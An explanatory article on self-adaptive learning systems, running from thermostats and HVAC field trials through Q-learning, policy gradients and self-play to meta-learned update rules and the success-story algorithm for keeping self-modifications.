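# Self-adaptive learning systems and the link between reinforcement learning and self-improvement

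## What it means for a system to learn from its own actions

A self-adaptive learning system is a machine or program that changes its own behaviour by acting, observing what follows and keeping what works. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, is the general theory of such systems: a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later results score higher. Engineers use it to run heating equipment and manage computer services, and developers of large language models (the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants) use it to train their products. Those models mostly stop learning once they are released, while other systems keep learning in use. People call both kinds "self-improving", although they can behave very differently after a year in service.

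### From a thermostat to a controller that learns

Heating is a convenient example because engineers have built controllers for it at almost every level of sophistication. The simplest is the on/off thermostat. With a target of 20 °C and a one-degree gap between its switching points, it turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 20 °C, and makes no change in between. The gap prevents constant switching but makes the room less comfortable. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) report in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that room temperature usually swings by at least 1.1 °C under on/off control, and that a narrower gap causes more switching and more wear. A thermostat responds to the room's temperature, but its switching rule stays the same however long it operates.

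An adaptive controller re-estimates its settings while it runs. In one type, called self-tuning control, the controller holds a small model of the house, perhaps with one figure for how fast the building loses heat and another for how strongly it responds to heating. If the owner insulates the loft, the temperature falls more slowly overnight than the model predicted. An estimation routine then revises the heat-loss figure, and a formula that an engineer wrote in advance turns the new figure into new settings. Adaptive control emerged in the 1960s, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), and reinforcement learning took shape later, when researchers connected an algorithm meant for neural networks with that earlier work.

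A learning controller depends much less on the engineer's formula. It tries an action, such as sending cooler water through the floor on a sunny morning, receives a score based on the resulting comfort and power use, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. In practice, learning control and adaptive control overlap, since a controller can re-estimate a model of the house and learn from scores at the same time.

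The strongest kind of system would improve how it learns. A controller of this kind would use its own record to work out how far one bad day should shift its settings and how often to revise them. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial in an Indiana house where the engineers made these decisions instead. They compared three sizes of adjustment on old data, and they scheduled updates every two hours on the first day and every midnight afterwards.

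### Agent, environment, policy and reward

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the system that chooses actions, and the *environment* is everything outside it that responds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a family house in Madrid. Its environment was the building, the heat pump, the weather and the occupants. Every half hour, the agent received readings such as room temperatures, humidity, sunshine and the time of day. It then chose a temperature between 25 and 45 °C for the water leaving the heat pump, and a position for each valve in the floor circuits.

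The rule that turns readings into actions is the *policy*, here a neural network. The *reward* is the number that scores what followed. For the Madrid house it was:

r = −w · a · P / √(1 + C) − (1 − w) · b · C

P is the heat pump's power draw in watts. C is the number of degrees by which rooms stray outside their comfort bands, averaged over the house. The constants a and b bring the two quantities to a similar scale, and w, which the team set at 0.75, fixes the weight of energy relative to comfort. Both terms carry a minus sign, so the best possible score is zero. The square root reduces the penalty for using power when rooms are uncomfortable. When every room is comfortable, power counts in full; when rooms average three degrees outside the band, √(1 + 3) is 2 and the penalty for the same power is halved, so the agent can use energy to warm the house again at a smaller penalty. The formula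 contains no instruction about valves or water temperature. The engineers specified the goal and left the agent to learn how to reach it. The agent learns to raise the total reward over time, not just the next score, which matters because a heated floor warms and cools slowly.

*Training* is the phase in which experience changes the policy, and *deployment* is the period in which the system does real work for its users. In Madrid, the team trained the policy on 200 simulated heating seasons, or more than a million half-hourly decisions, and then let it run the occupied house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 with no further training. It kept the rooms mostly within their comfort bands, with small excursions that the team attributes largely to spring sunshine. The trial supports the claim that such a policy can run a real house, but it provides little evidence about savings because the weather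 was mild and the team ran no other controller for comparison.

The policy in that house still responded to every reading, closing valves when rooms grew warm and opening them when they cooled. But the mapping from readings to actions stayed as training had left it, and where the simulation had been wrong, the team corrected the errors. The house lacked two of the sensors the simulation had assumed, so the team retrained the policy without them. Showers taken with the bathroom door open spread humidity through the house in a way the simulation had not shown, so the team rebuilt that part of the simulation.

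By contrast, the Indiana controller first learned to imitate the existing heating controls from their records, so that it would behave tolerably from the start, and then kept training in the occupied house. Each midnight it compared the day's temperatures with its predictions, revised its model of the building, and adjusted how heavily its planning weighted temperature relative to power.

### Self-adaptive software: a loop around a system

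Software engineers, by contrast, took up self-adaptation because large computer systems were difficult to run by hand. Kephart and Chess (2003), writing from IBM, argued in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that such systems were growing beyond what people could configure and repair, and would have to manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. Researchers still organise the field around the design they proposed, in which a *managed system* does the useful work and a *managing system* watches it and changes it. In the Indiana house, the heat pump with its factory controls would be the managed system, and the new controller, which altered only the thermostat's target temperature, would be the managing system.

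The managing system runs a loop that goes by the name MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. For a heating system the loop would run as follows:

- *Monitor*: collect room temperatures, power use and the weather forecast, and update the shared knowledge, which includes a model of the house and the owner's goals.
- *Analyse*: check whether the house is meeting those goals or is about to miss them, and if so, work out which alternative settings are available and what each would probably do.
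- *Plan*: choose the best alternative and set out the steps for reaching it.
- *Execute*: send the commands to the heating.

A self-adaptive system doesn't have to learn. Weyns, Litoiu and colleagues note in *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021) that in the simplest loops, planning means picking an action when a condition holds. For example, a cloud service might add a virtual machine whenever it fails to answer requests within two seconds. More elaborate loops simulate each option before choosing, weigh cost against reliability, or restructure the software. Kephart and Chess imagined an accounting system that installs an upgrade, finds faulty output in its tests and goes back to the old version by itself. Such a system would be useful, but it would respond to every bad upgrade in the same way, however many it had already handled.

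Machine learning can play different roles in a self-adaptive system, depending on where in the adaptation loop it is used. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021), a review of 109 studies, separates the adaptation problem from the learning problem. For a cloud service, the adaptation problem is to keep users satisfied at low cost while demand changes, and a learning problem inside it might be to predict the demand. The review describes a statistical estimator that keeps the monitor's model up to date, a classifier that removes unpromising options before the analyser evaluates them, and a form of reinforcement learning that rewrites the rules for adding and removing machines. The last is the most relevant here because it improves from the results of its own actions, whereas an estimator or a classifier can improve from incoming data alone.

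Learning of that kind is difficult in a system that people rely on. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, pointed out that a learner normally needs to try unfamiliar actions, some of them bad, while owners expect a running system to work well from the start. He also noted that a modern database may have several hundred adjustable settings, of which a learner could handle perhaps one or two dozen in reasonable time. To get around the problem, the Madrid heating project did all its trial and error in simulation, while the Indiana project avoided deliberate experiments in the house. The Indiana team later suspected that the lack of experiments was one reason some of the controller's estimates were inaccurate.

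### Adapting, learning and self-improvement

*Adapting* means continuing to perform well as conditions change. A system can adapt for years without improving. The Indiana study's second controller, for example, used a model of the house that engineers had set in advance. Every twelve hours, the controller adapted to the coming weather by recalculating how heavily to count discomfort, but its model of the house stayed the same throughout the trial.

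Gheibi and colleagues adopt the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's testable definition of *learning*, under which a program learns from some experience if its performance at a class of tasks, by a stated measure, improves with that experience. A controller that revises itself every night is learning only if its performance by that measure improves with experience.

The Indiana results do not show whether a controller that keeps updating saves more energy than one with a fixed model. Compared with a constant target temperature, the updating controller cut heating energy by 20.9 per cent (uncertainty range 2.6 to 38.3 per cent) and the fixed one by 18.1 per cent, a difference well within chance. Part of the saving came from keeping the house colder, at an average of 18.3 °C under the updating controller and 19.9 °C under the constant target. After Mulayim and colleagues corrected for indoor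 temperature, the savings were 8.0 per cent for the updating controller and 11.3 per cent for the fixed one, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The controller showed real signs of learning by correcting an early mistake. The house got too cold at first, and an occupant complained on the second day, but by then the controller had begun to give temperature far more importance. Over the month, however, its estimate of solar heating drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house, and most of its other estimates were still changing when the trial ended. A longer trial might have settled them. The month gives no good evidence that nightly updating worked better than a well-made fixed model.

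*Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in performance that a system's own activity produces. In a stronger sense, it is a gain in the ability to learn, which would require the system to change how it learns, as at the top of the ladder above. The Madrid policy fits the ordinary sense during training because it learned from experience generated by its own simulated actions, although engineers chose the reward, built the simulation and picked the best version at the end. In deployment, it adapted to the weather but did not improve. A claim that a system "improves itself" is hard to assess without knowing which sense is meant and whether the gain came before or during deployment.

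### Where a language model agent can store what it learns

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training. A language model *agent* is a model inside a program that lets it act by carrying out the commands it writes and returning the results as text. Such agents can also take over parts of the loop in self-adaptive software. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, found proposals for language models that interpret system logs, draw up plans, analyse failed attempts and save successful ones as skills for later use.

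Suppose an agent of this kind runs the Madrid house and finds that the living room, which has a large glass front, overheats on clear afternoons. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays, lists five components of an agent that could retain such a lesson:

- *The weights.* Further training could adjust them so that the model closes the living-room valve early on clear days without any reminder.
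- *The context window*, which is the text the model is currently reading. If yesterday's temperature log is in it, the model can take the overheating into account. This is *in-context learning*, and it normally lasts only as long as the session.
- *Memory files.* The agent can write itself a note about the valve, and the program can load that note next time. Coding agents already do this with instruction files, such as one named CLAUDE.md.
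- *The surrounding program.* Someone, possibly the agent, could change it so that it always fetches a sunshine forecast before asking the model for a plan.
- *Tools.* The agent could write a small calculator for solar heating and keep it for later use.

When releasing a model, a developer normally fixes its weights, saving one version, called a *checkpoint*, and running it for every user. Even a long conversation does not change the weights. If a user corrects a mistake, the model may well avoid it for the rest of the session, because the correction is now part of the text it is processing. A new session starts without the correction unless a program saved it. The weights change only when the developer trains and releases a new version, much as the Madrid controller changed only when its engineers went back to their simulation.

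The comparison with the Madrid controller is limited, because a language model agent can keep notes even when its weights are fixed, and that controller could not. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts any agent that receives lasting updates during deployment as a continual learner, then grades it on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and abilities, and whether it keeps the ones it had. An agent with a single notes file meets this definition, though only weakly. Its note about the living-room valve would help one household, while the model's weights would stay the same for every user.

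## How reinforcement learning turns trial and error into improvement

The Madrid heating policy improved over 200 simulated seasons because a learning rule repeatedly used scores to adjust it. This is hard because a score is a single number that may arrive long after the decision that earned it, and it does not include the right decision. For example, the agent cannot tell from a poor comfort score at midnight which valve it should have opened at noon. Researchers have a standard way of stating this problem and two main families of learning rules for solving it.

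### States, values and the discounted return

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, Watkins (1989) treated reinforcement learning as learning to control a *Markov decision process*. This process has states (the situations an agent can be in), actions available in each state, and fixed probabilities that each action will lead to each next state and reward. The agent need not know these probabilities. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state carries as much information about what comes next as the whole history would. In the Madrid house, a state containing only the room temperature would violate this assumption, because the floor keeps warming the room for hours after hot water has run through it. Adding the floor temperature to the state makes the assumption more reasonable.

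The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, uses the discounted return, which after step t is:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At zero, only the next reward counts. At 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as about 1.2 if it comes twenty steps later.

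A *value function* gives the return that an agent can expect from a given starting point. For a state s and a policy π it is:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | the agent is in s and follows π]

where E means the average over everything that could happen. A state can pay nothing and still have a high value, because good states usually follow it. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, suggest that the central role of estimating values is arguably the most important thing researchers have learned about the subject in six decades.

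An agent can choose actions more easily using Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If its Q values are correct, it can pick the action with the largest value, without planning or a model of the environment. Correct Q values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. An engineer could solve these equations directly if all the probabilities were known and there were few states. Usually the probabilities are unknown or there are far too many states, as in backgammon, which has more than 10²⁰.

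### Q-learning on a two-state chain

Watkins's thesis also introduced Q-learning, which works towards the solution from experience. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The step size α sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

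Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, with a single action in each. The action in A leads to B and gives no reward. The action in B gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In this example, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and both estimates start at zero.

On the first pass, the agent receives no reward for leaving A and arrives in B, whose estimate is still 0, so Q(A) stays at 0. In B it receives a reward of 10, so Q(B) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5.

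On the second pass, leaving A again pays nothing, but B now has an estimate of 5. So Q(A) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25, and Q(B) becomes 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5. Further passes continue the pattern:

| Pass | Q(A) | Q(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Limit | 9 | 10 |

The action in A produces no reward itself, but its estimate rises towards 9 because credit for the reward of 10 passes back from B. Credit moves back one state per pass, so in a chain of fifty states, the first state's estimate would stay at zero until the fiftieth pass. Researchers have therefore developed extensions that update several earlier states at once.

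Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability one. Their proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one step the agent has taken (state, action, reward, next state), and the cards are stacked in order. To take an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the right state and action, then flips a biased coin to decide whether to accept it or keep looking. After accepting a card, the player collects its reward and continues from its next state, using only the cards below. Watkins and Dayan showed that the Q-learning table always holds the exact optimal values for this game, and that the game resembles the real environment more closely as the stack grows. The table's values therefore converge to the correct values for the real environment.

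The theorem requires that rewards are bounded, that each pair of state and action has its own table entry, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. All the experience must also come from one unchanging environment. The step size in the chain example stays fixed at 0.5, which violates the step-size condition but does no harm because the reward at B is always exactly 10. If that reward were randomly 0 or 20, Q(B) would never settle, because each update would move it halfway towards one of those values.

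### The exploration problem

So far the agent has had no choices to make. Suppose it can also stop at A for an immediate reward of 3. Going on is better because it is worth 9, but the agent has to discover that. If it stops on its first visit, Q(A, stop) rises to 1.5 while Q(A, go on) is still zero. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will then stop on every later visit. Its estimate for stopping will become very accurate, but it will never reach B and so never learn that going on is better.

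This is the conflict between *exploitation*, using what the agent has already learned, and *exploration*, trying something else to learn more. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With ε at 0.1, the agent above would go on from A about once in twenty visits. Its third trip to B would raise Q(A, go on) to 4.5, above the 3 for stopping, and going on would then become its usual choice. Reaching that point would take about sixty visits on average, nearly all with a reward of 3. Even afterwards, the agent would still stop needlessly on one visit in twenty unless ε decreased over time.

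One better rule, *softmax*, gives actions with higher estimated values a higher probability, so the agent seldom tries those that look terrible. Others direct exploration towards actions whose effects are most uncertain. In principle, an agent could balance exploration and exploitation perfectly by treating its own knowledge as part of the state, but Barto notes that the calculation is infeasible for most tasks of interest. Control engineers call this conflict control versus identification.

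### Adjusting the policy directly

The second family of learning rules skips the table of values and changes the policy itself. Let θ stand for the weights of a policy network and J(θ) for the return it can expect. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to move the weights so that J rises fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)]

π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step t, and G is the return of the whole episode. In practice, the agent runs some episodes and then shifts its weights so that the actions it took become more probable, with a bigger shift after a bigger return.

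The method suits neural networks, and it can work when the state information is too poor for the Markov assumption to hold. Its weakness is that it reinforces every action in a successful episode equally, including the bad ones, so it must average over many episodes to distinguish good actions from bad. *Actor-critic* methods reduce this problem by learning a value function alongside the policy and using it to judge each action separately.

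The average in the formula runs over episodes that the current policy generates, so it needs *on-policy data*, meaning experience produced by the same version of the policy that is being updated. In the example with two actions in A, suppose one weight controls the probability p of going on, through the usual logistic curve. An episode in which the agent goes on pushes that weight up by 9 × (1 − p), and one in which it stops pushes the weight down by 3 × p. If p is 0.8 and the data are on-policy, the average push is 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.96, so the weight rises, as it should.

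If the data come from an older version of the policy that went on only 20 per cent of the time, the average push becomes 0.2 × 1.8 − 0.8 × 2.4 = −1.56. The agent learns to avoid the better action because the old records contain far too many stops, each of which pushes it towards stopping. Practical versions of the method first subtract an average return from G, which would correct the direction in this example but leave the push more than three times too large.

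The learner can correct for this exactly by multiplying each push by the ratio of the new policy's probability for that action to the old one's, here 4 for going on and 0.25 for stopping, which restores 0.96. But an action that the old policy took once in a thousand times and the new one takes half the time would get a multiplier of 500, and a single lucky episode could then outweigh all the others. So developers usually collect fresh data after each small round of updates, as they do when they tune language models with group-based versions of this formula. Q-learning can learn from old or exploratory behaviour more easily, because its update uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent did there.

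### From learning automata to optimal control

Machines that learn by trial and error are older than either family. Mikhail Tsetlin and colleagues in the Soviet Union began work in the early 1960s on what researchers later named *learning automata*. A learning automaton assigns a probability to each action it can take. It picks an action, the environment responds with success or failure, and the automaton adjusts its probabilities. In one simple scheme, a success moves the chosen action's probability a tenth of the way towards 1 and a failure changes nothing. An action that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after one success and 0.595 after two. Over many trials, the probability of the action that succeeds most often usually approaches 1.

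In the terms used above, this is a decision process with one state and no consequences beyond the next response. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) describes how reinforcement learning extends this idea by making the choice of action depend on the state and by including long-term consequences in what counts as a "satisfactory" result. The paper's main argument concerns control engineering, and it explains how reinforcement learning relates to the thermostats and self-tuning controllers that this subject starts with.

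Those controllers do *tracking*, which means that an engineer supplies a target temperature, or a path for the temperature to follow, and the controller keeps the system close to it. Tracking doesn't help when the difficult part is finding the path. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a two-legged robot whose designer may not be able to specify in advance how each limb should move, but can easily state that the robot should go forward, keep its balance and avoid damaging itself. A reward can express these goals. *Optimal control* is the branch of control theory that deals with maximising such an overall measure. At the time, it received less attention than tracking, which was easier to analyse and gave more reliable controllers.

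Nearly all earlier adaptive methods for optimal control were *indirect*. They estimated a model of the system and then used it to recompute the best actions at every step, which takes a great deal of computation when the system is complicated. Q-learning is *direct* because it learns action values from experience without a model, and each step takes a few arithmetic operations.

Reinforcement learning does not require a model, but a model can still be useful. Sutton and colleagues point to Sutton's own Dyna design, in which the agent applies one learning rule to both real experience and imaginary experience from a model, while also correcting the model.

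Reinforcement learning also does not need labeled examples. In *supervised learning*, which produces most image classifiers, each training example comes with the correct answer. A reward indicates only how good the agent's action was, not which action would have been best, so the agent has to compare alternatives by trying them. This is useful when nobody has the right answers, but it wastes effort when they are available.

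Reinforcement learning generalises older control methods in the sense that it can state a wider range of problems, including theirs. If the reward is minus the distance from 20 °C, for example, a thermostat's job becomes a reinforcement learning problem with a very simple solution. The newer methods do not replace the older ones, however. For linear tracking tasks, an engineer can compute a good controller from a model with little computation, and Sutton and colleagues accept that the choice between direct and indirect methods matters much less there.

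### How a better policy produces better data

A reinforcement learning agent's training data change with its policy, whereas an image classifier's training set stays the same however good the classifier gets. An agent that always stops in state A has data only about A, but once it starts going on to state B, it collects data about B too. Similarly, a chess beginner who always loses within fifteen moves never gets to practise endgames.

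If an agent has the correct values for its current policy and switches to the actions with the highest values, the new policy is mathematically guaranteed to perform at least as well as the old one. The agent can then measure the new policy's values and switch again. Real agents have only estimates of these values, so their policies tend to improve but are not guaranteed to. A policy can also get worse and collect poor data, which the agent then learns from. Barto remarks that in practice it usually matters more for a system to keep improving than to reach the best possible behaviour.

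### Self-play from checkers to AlphaZero

The loop works best when the opponent also improves. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than its programmer. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of 16 features it selected from a list of 38. One copy of the program, Alpha, learned by comparing its score for an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one, then adjusting its weights to make the two agree. This is close to what the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule does.

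The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get it unstuck.

In its first 28 games against Beta, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, including five of the last seven, although by then observers were describing it as better than an average player. The losses are weak evidence of decline, because Beta was a copy of Alpha at an earlier high point. Samuel judged the learning surprisingly fast but erratic. He then slowed the introduction of new features and required a majority of wins before Beta copied Alpha. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had disabled the copying for some of the tests.

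Three decades later, a neural network replaced the weighted sum. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that began with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Its first games were aimless and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version with no built-in knowledge of good play matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used features he had designed by hand.

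Later versions of TD-Gammon added those features and did much better. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, while version 2.1 lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Forty games is a small sample for a dice game. *TD-Gammon*, an encyclopaedia entry on the program, reports a longer test in 1998, in which the program lost to the world champion by 8 points over 100 games. The entry also puts version 2.1's training at 1.5 million games. The program's effect on human experts is perhaps better evidence of its strength. For thirty years, they had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. After Robertie published the program's analysis in favour of a different move, some leading players tried it and won, and slotting virtually disappeared from tournaments.

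Tesauro thought backgammon had been a lucky choice. The dice forced the network into a wide range of positions, so it didn't need a separate way to explore. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may visit only a narrow set of positions and settle on a bad strategy that works against its own equally bad replies. Researchers had already seen this failure in checkers and Go.

Programs for those games therefore need artificial randomness, and AlphaZero had it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave this DeepMind program the rules of chess and a network with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the final result. During training, the program ran 800 simulated continuations before each move and used them to compute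 revised move probabilities, m. These tend to be better than the network's first guesses because the search has looked ahead. After a game with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training changes the weights θ so as to reduce:

(z − v)² − Σ m log p + c‖θ‖²

AlphaZero trains its network on a loss function with three terms. The first pulls the predicted result of the game towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's first guesses about moves towards the conclusions of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The next search then starts from better guesses and reaches better conclusions, which become the next training targets.

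In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program that experts had refined by hand, after four hours of training. The full training run lasted nine hours and used 5,000 specialised chips to generate 44 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The same algorithm also beat a champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and a version of DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo Zero at Go, by 60 to 40. The learning method was general, though each game had its own separately trained network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that such a method could be both general and strong.

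AlphaGo Zero used a safeguard similar to Samuel's: a new network had to beat the current best one by a set margin before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest weights, which kept its data close to on-policy.

### What engineers still supply

All three programs improved through their own activity, but none of them chose what to improve at. Samuel fixed one term in his program's scoring so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. If the sign of that term were reversed, he wrote, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at doing so. Alpha's rule rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores, so a score that only counted the squares on the board would have satisfied it perfectly. The fixed term for piece advantage also ruled that out.

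AlphaZero's engineers also controlled its exploration and learning rule. They decided how much noise to add to the choice of moves, set the size of the weight adjustments, and reduced that size three times during training, to a thousandth of its starting value. After 44 million games, the program played far better chess, but it still could not revise how it learned. This is self-improvement in the ordinary sense, and a system that learned its own learning rule would come closer to the strong sense.

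Games also offer unlimited practice at no risk, because a computer can simulate them perfectly. Tesauro expected this advantage to disappear in areas such as robotics and financial trading, and recommended starting with problems that engineers could at least mostly simulate. The Madrid team started with a simulation of its house, but still had to correct the simulation afterwards.

Reinforcement learning has worked in practice in cases that its mathematical guarantees do not cover. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires the learner to store its estimates in a table. A neural network instead generalises across similar states, so correcting one estimate changes others, and researchers have found cases in which Q-learning with such approximations fails to converge. The theorem also does not cover self-play, because the opponent is part of the learner's environment and keeps changing. TD-Gammon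 and AlphaZero worked anyway, but this is evidence about those games more than a general assurance. Outside games, the environment can change for reasons unrelated to the learner's progress. For example, if the owner of a heated house insulates the loft, every value the agent learned beforehand reflects a building that lost heat faster.

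## Systems that improve their own way of learning

Systems that improve through their own activity fall into three levels, which differ in what changes, what judges the change and what stays fixed.

| Level | What changes | What judges the change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule improves the policy | The policy | The reward | The learning rule and the reward |
| A learned rule improves the learning | The rule that updates the policy | The performance of agents that learn with the rule | The outer rule and the practice environments |
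| The system rewrites itself | Its own code or weights | A proof, a record of reward, or a test | Usually the test and the procedure for accepting changes |

The Madrid heating policy, TD-Gammon and AlphaZero all improved using a learning rule they could not change. The other two levels are rarer and overlap somewhat, since a system that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its learning rule.

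### Learning the learning rule

*Meta-learning* uses two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary learning, in which an agent practises and a rule updates its policy. The outer loop adjusts that rule based on how well the agent ends up performing.

Suppose the outer loop can choose only the step size α for the chain of two states, A and B. After two passes, the agent's estimate for A is 2.25 with α at 0.5, and 9, the correct value, with α at 1. An outer loop that compared these settings would choose 1, and later agents would learn such chains faster. But if the reward at B were randomly 0 or 20, a step size of 1 would make the estimate for B jump to the most recent reward each time. The outer loop finds a rule that suits its practice environments, so finding a rule for general use requires a wide range of environments.

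Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, considered learning the whole update rule rather than choosing one number. They called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to ideas as basic as value functions. Five years later, a DeepMind team published a learned update rule in *Nature*. The project's own summary, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), explains how the team found it.

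In an actor-critic method, an engineer decides that the agent should predict its return and writes the formula that uses the prediction. DeepMind's agents instead make extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning. A second neural network, the *meta-network*, takes the predictions and the rewards and produces the loss, which is the quantity that each agent's training tries to reduce. With θ for an agent's weights, η for the meta-network's weights, and α and β for step sizes, the two loops are roughly:

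Inner: θ ← θ − α ∇θ L(θ, η)

Outer: η ← η + β ∇η J(θ after a run of inner updates)

L is the loss that the meta-network defines, and J is the return that the agent then achieves. The outer gradient, or *meta-gradient*, measures how a small change in the meta-network would have altered the agent's learning and therefore its return. Calculating it takes a lot of computation because the effect has to be traced through every inner update. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents update themselves more or less at random. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel in their own environments, all using the same meta-network, and the learning rule gradually improves.

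The team first ran this process on 57 Atari games and named the resulting rule Disco57. According to reading notes on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any earlier rule designed by hand. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale that normally puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1. However, the outer loop developed the rule on these same games, so results elsewhere are better evidence of a general method. Disco57 also performed well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments that were not used to discover it. The team then added both collections to the practice set, which produced a stronger rule, Disco103. They also tried both rules on three other games (Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban), and report that the rules beat or compete with the best existing ones on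 several hard benchmarks.

Some of the unlabeled predictions turned out to forecast large rewards, and others forecast how random the policy would soon become. So the process found useful quantities that its designers had not specified.

This is a gain in the ability to learn, which is the strong sense of self-improvement. But an agent that uses Disco103 today is back at the first level, because the rule stopped changing when the discovery process ended and the agent's own experience cannot revise it. People also wrote the outer loop. Which kind of outer loop works best is not well established, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained of a severe lack of comparisons in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

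### Deciding which changes to keep

Engineers could add another loop to learn the outer rule, but that loop would need a rule of its own. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, avoided this regress by making learning one of the actions that a policy can select. The agent can run a learning algorithm at any time, and this action differs from others, such as turning left, only in that it changes the policy. If parts of the learning algorithm are stored in the policy, the agent can also change how it learns. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997), in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, call this "learning to learn".

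An agent with this much freedom can easily ruin itself. The *success-story algorithm* therefore keeps a change only if the agent's reward per unit of time since that change is higher than its reward per unit of time since the previous surviving change, or since the start if there is none. At each check the agent records the time and its total reward, and it saves the old version of anything it alters afterwards. If R(t) is the total reward by time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on mark the start of the surviving changes, they must satisfy:

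R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

If the most recent change breaks this condition, the agent undoes it and tests the next most recent change. Suppose an agent changes its policy at step 100, when its total reward is 10, and again at step 200, when the total is 30. The total is 60 at step 300 and 68 at step 400.

| Reward per step since | At step 300 | At step 400 |
|---|---|---|
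| The start | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| The first change | 0.250 | 0.193 |
| The second change | 0.300 | 0.190 |

At step 300 the agent keeps both changes. By step 400 the rate since the second change has fallen just below the rate since the first, so the agent undoes the second. It keeps the first because 0.193 is still higher than 0.170.

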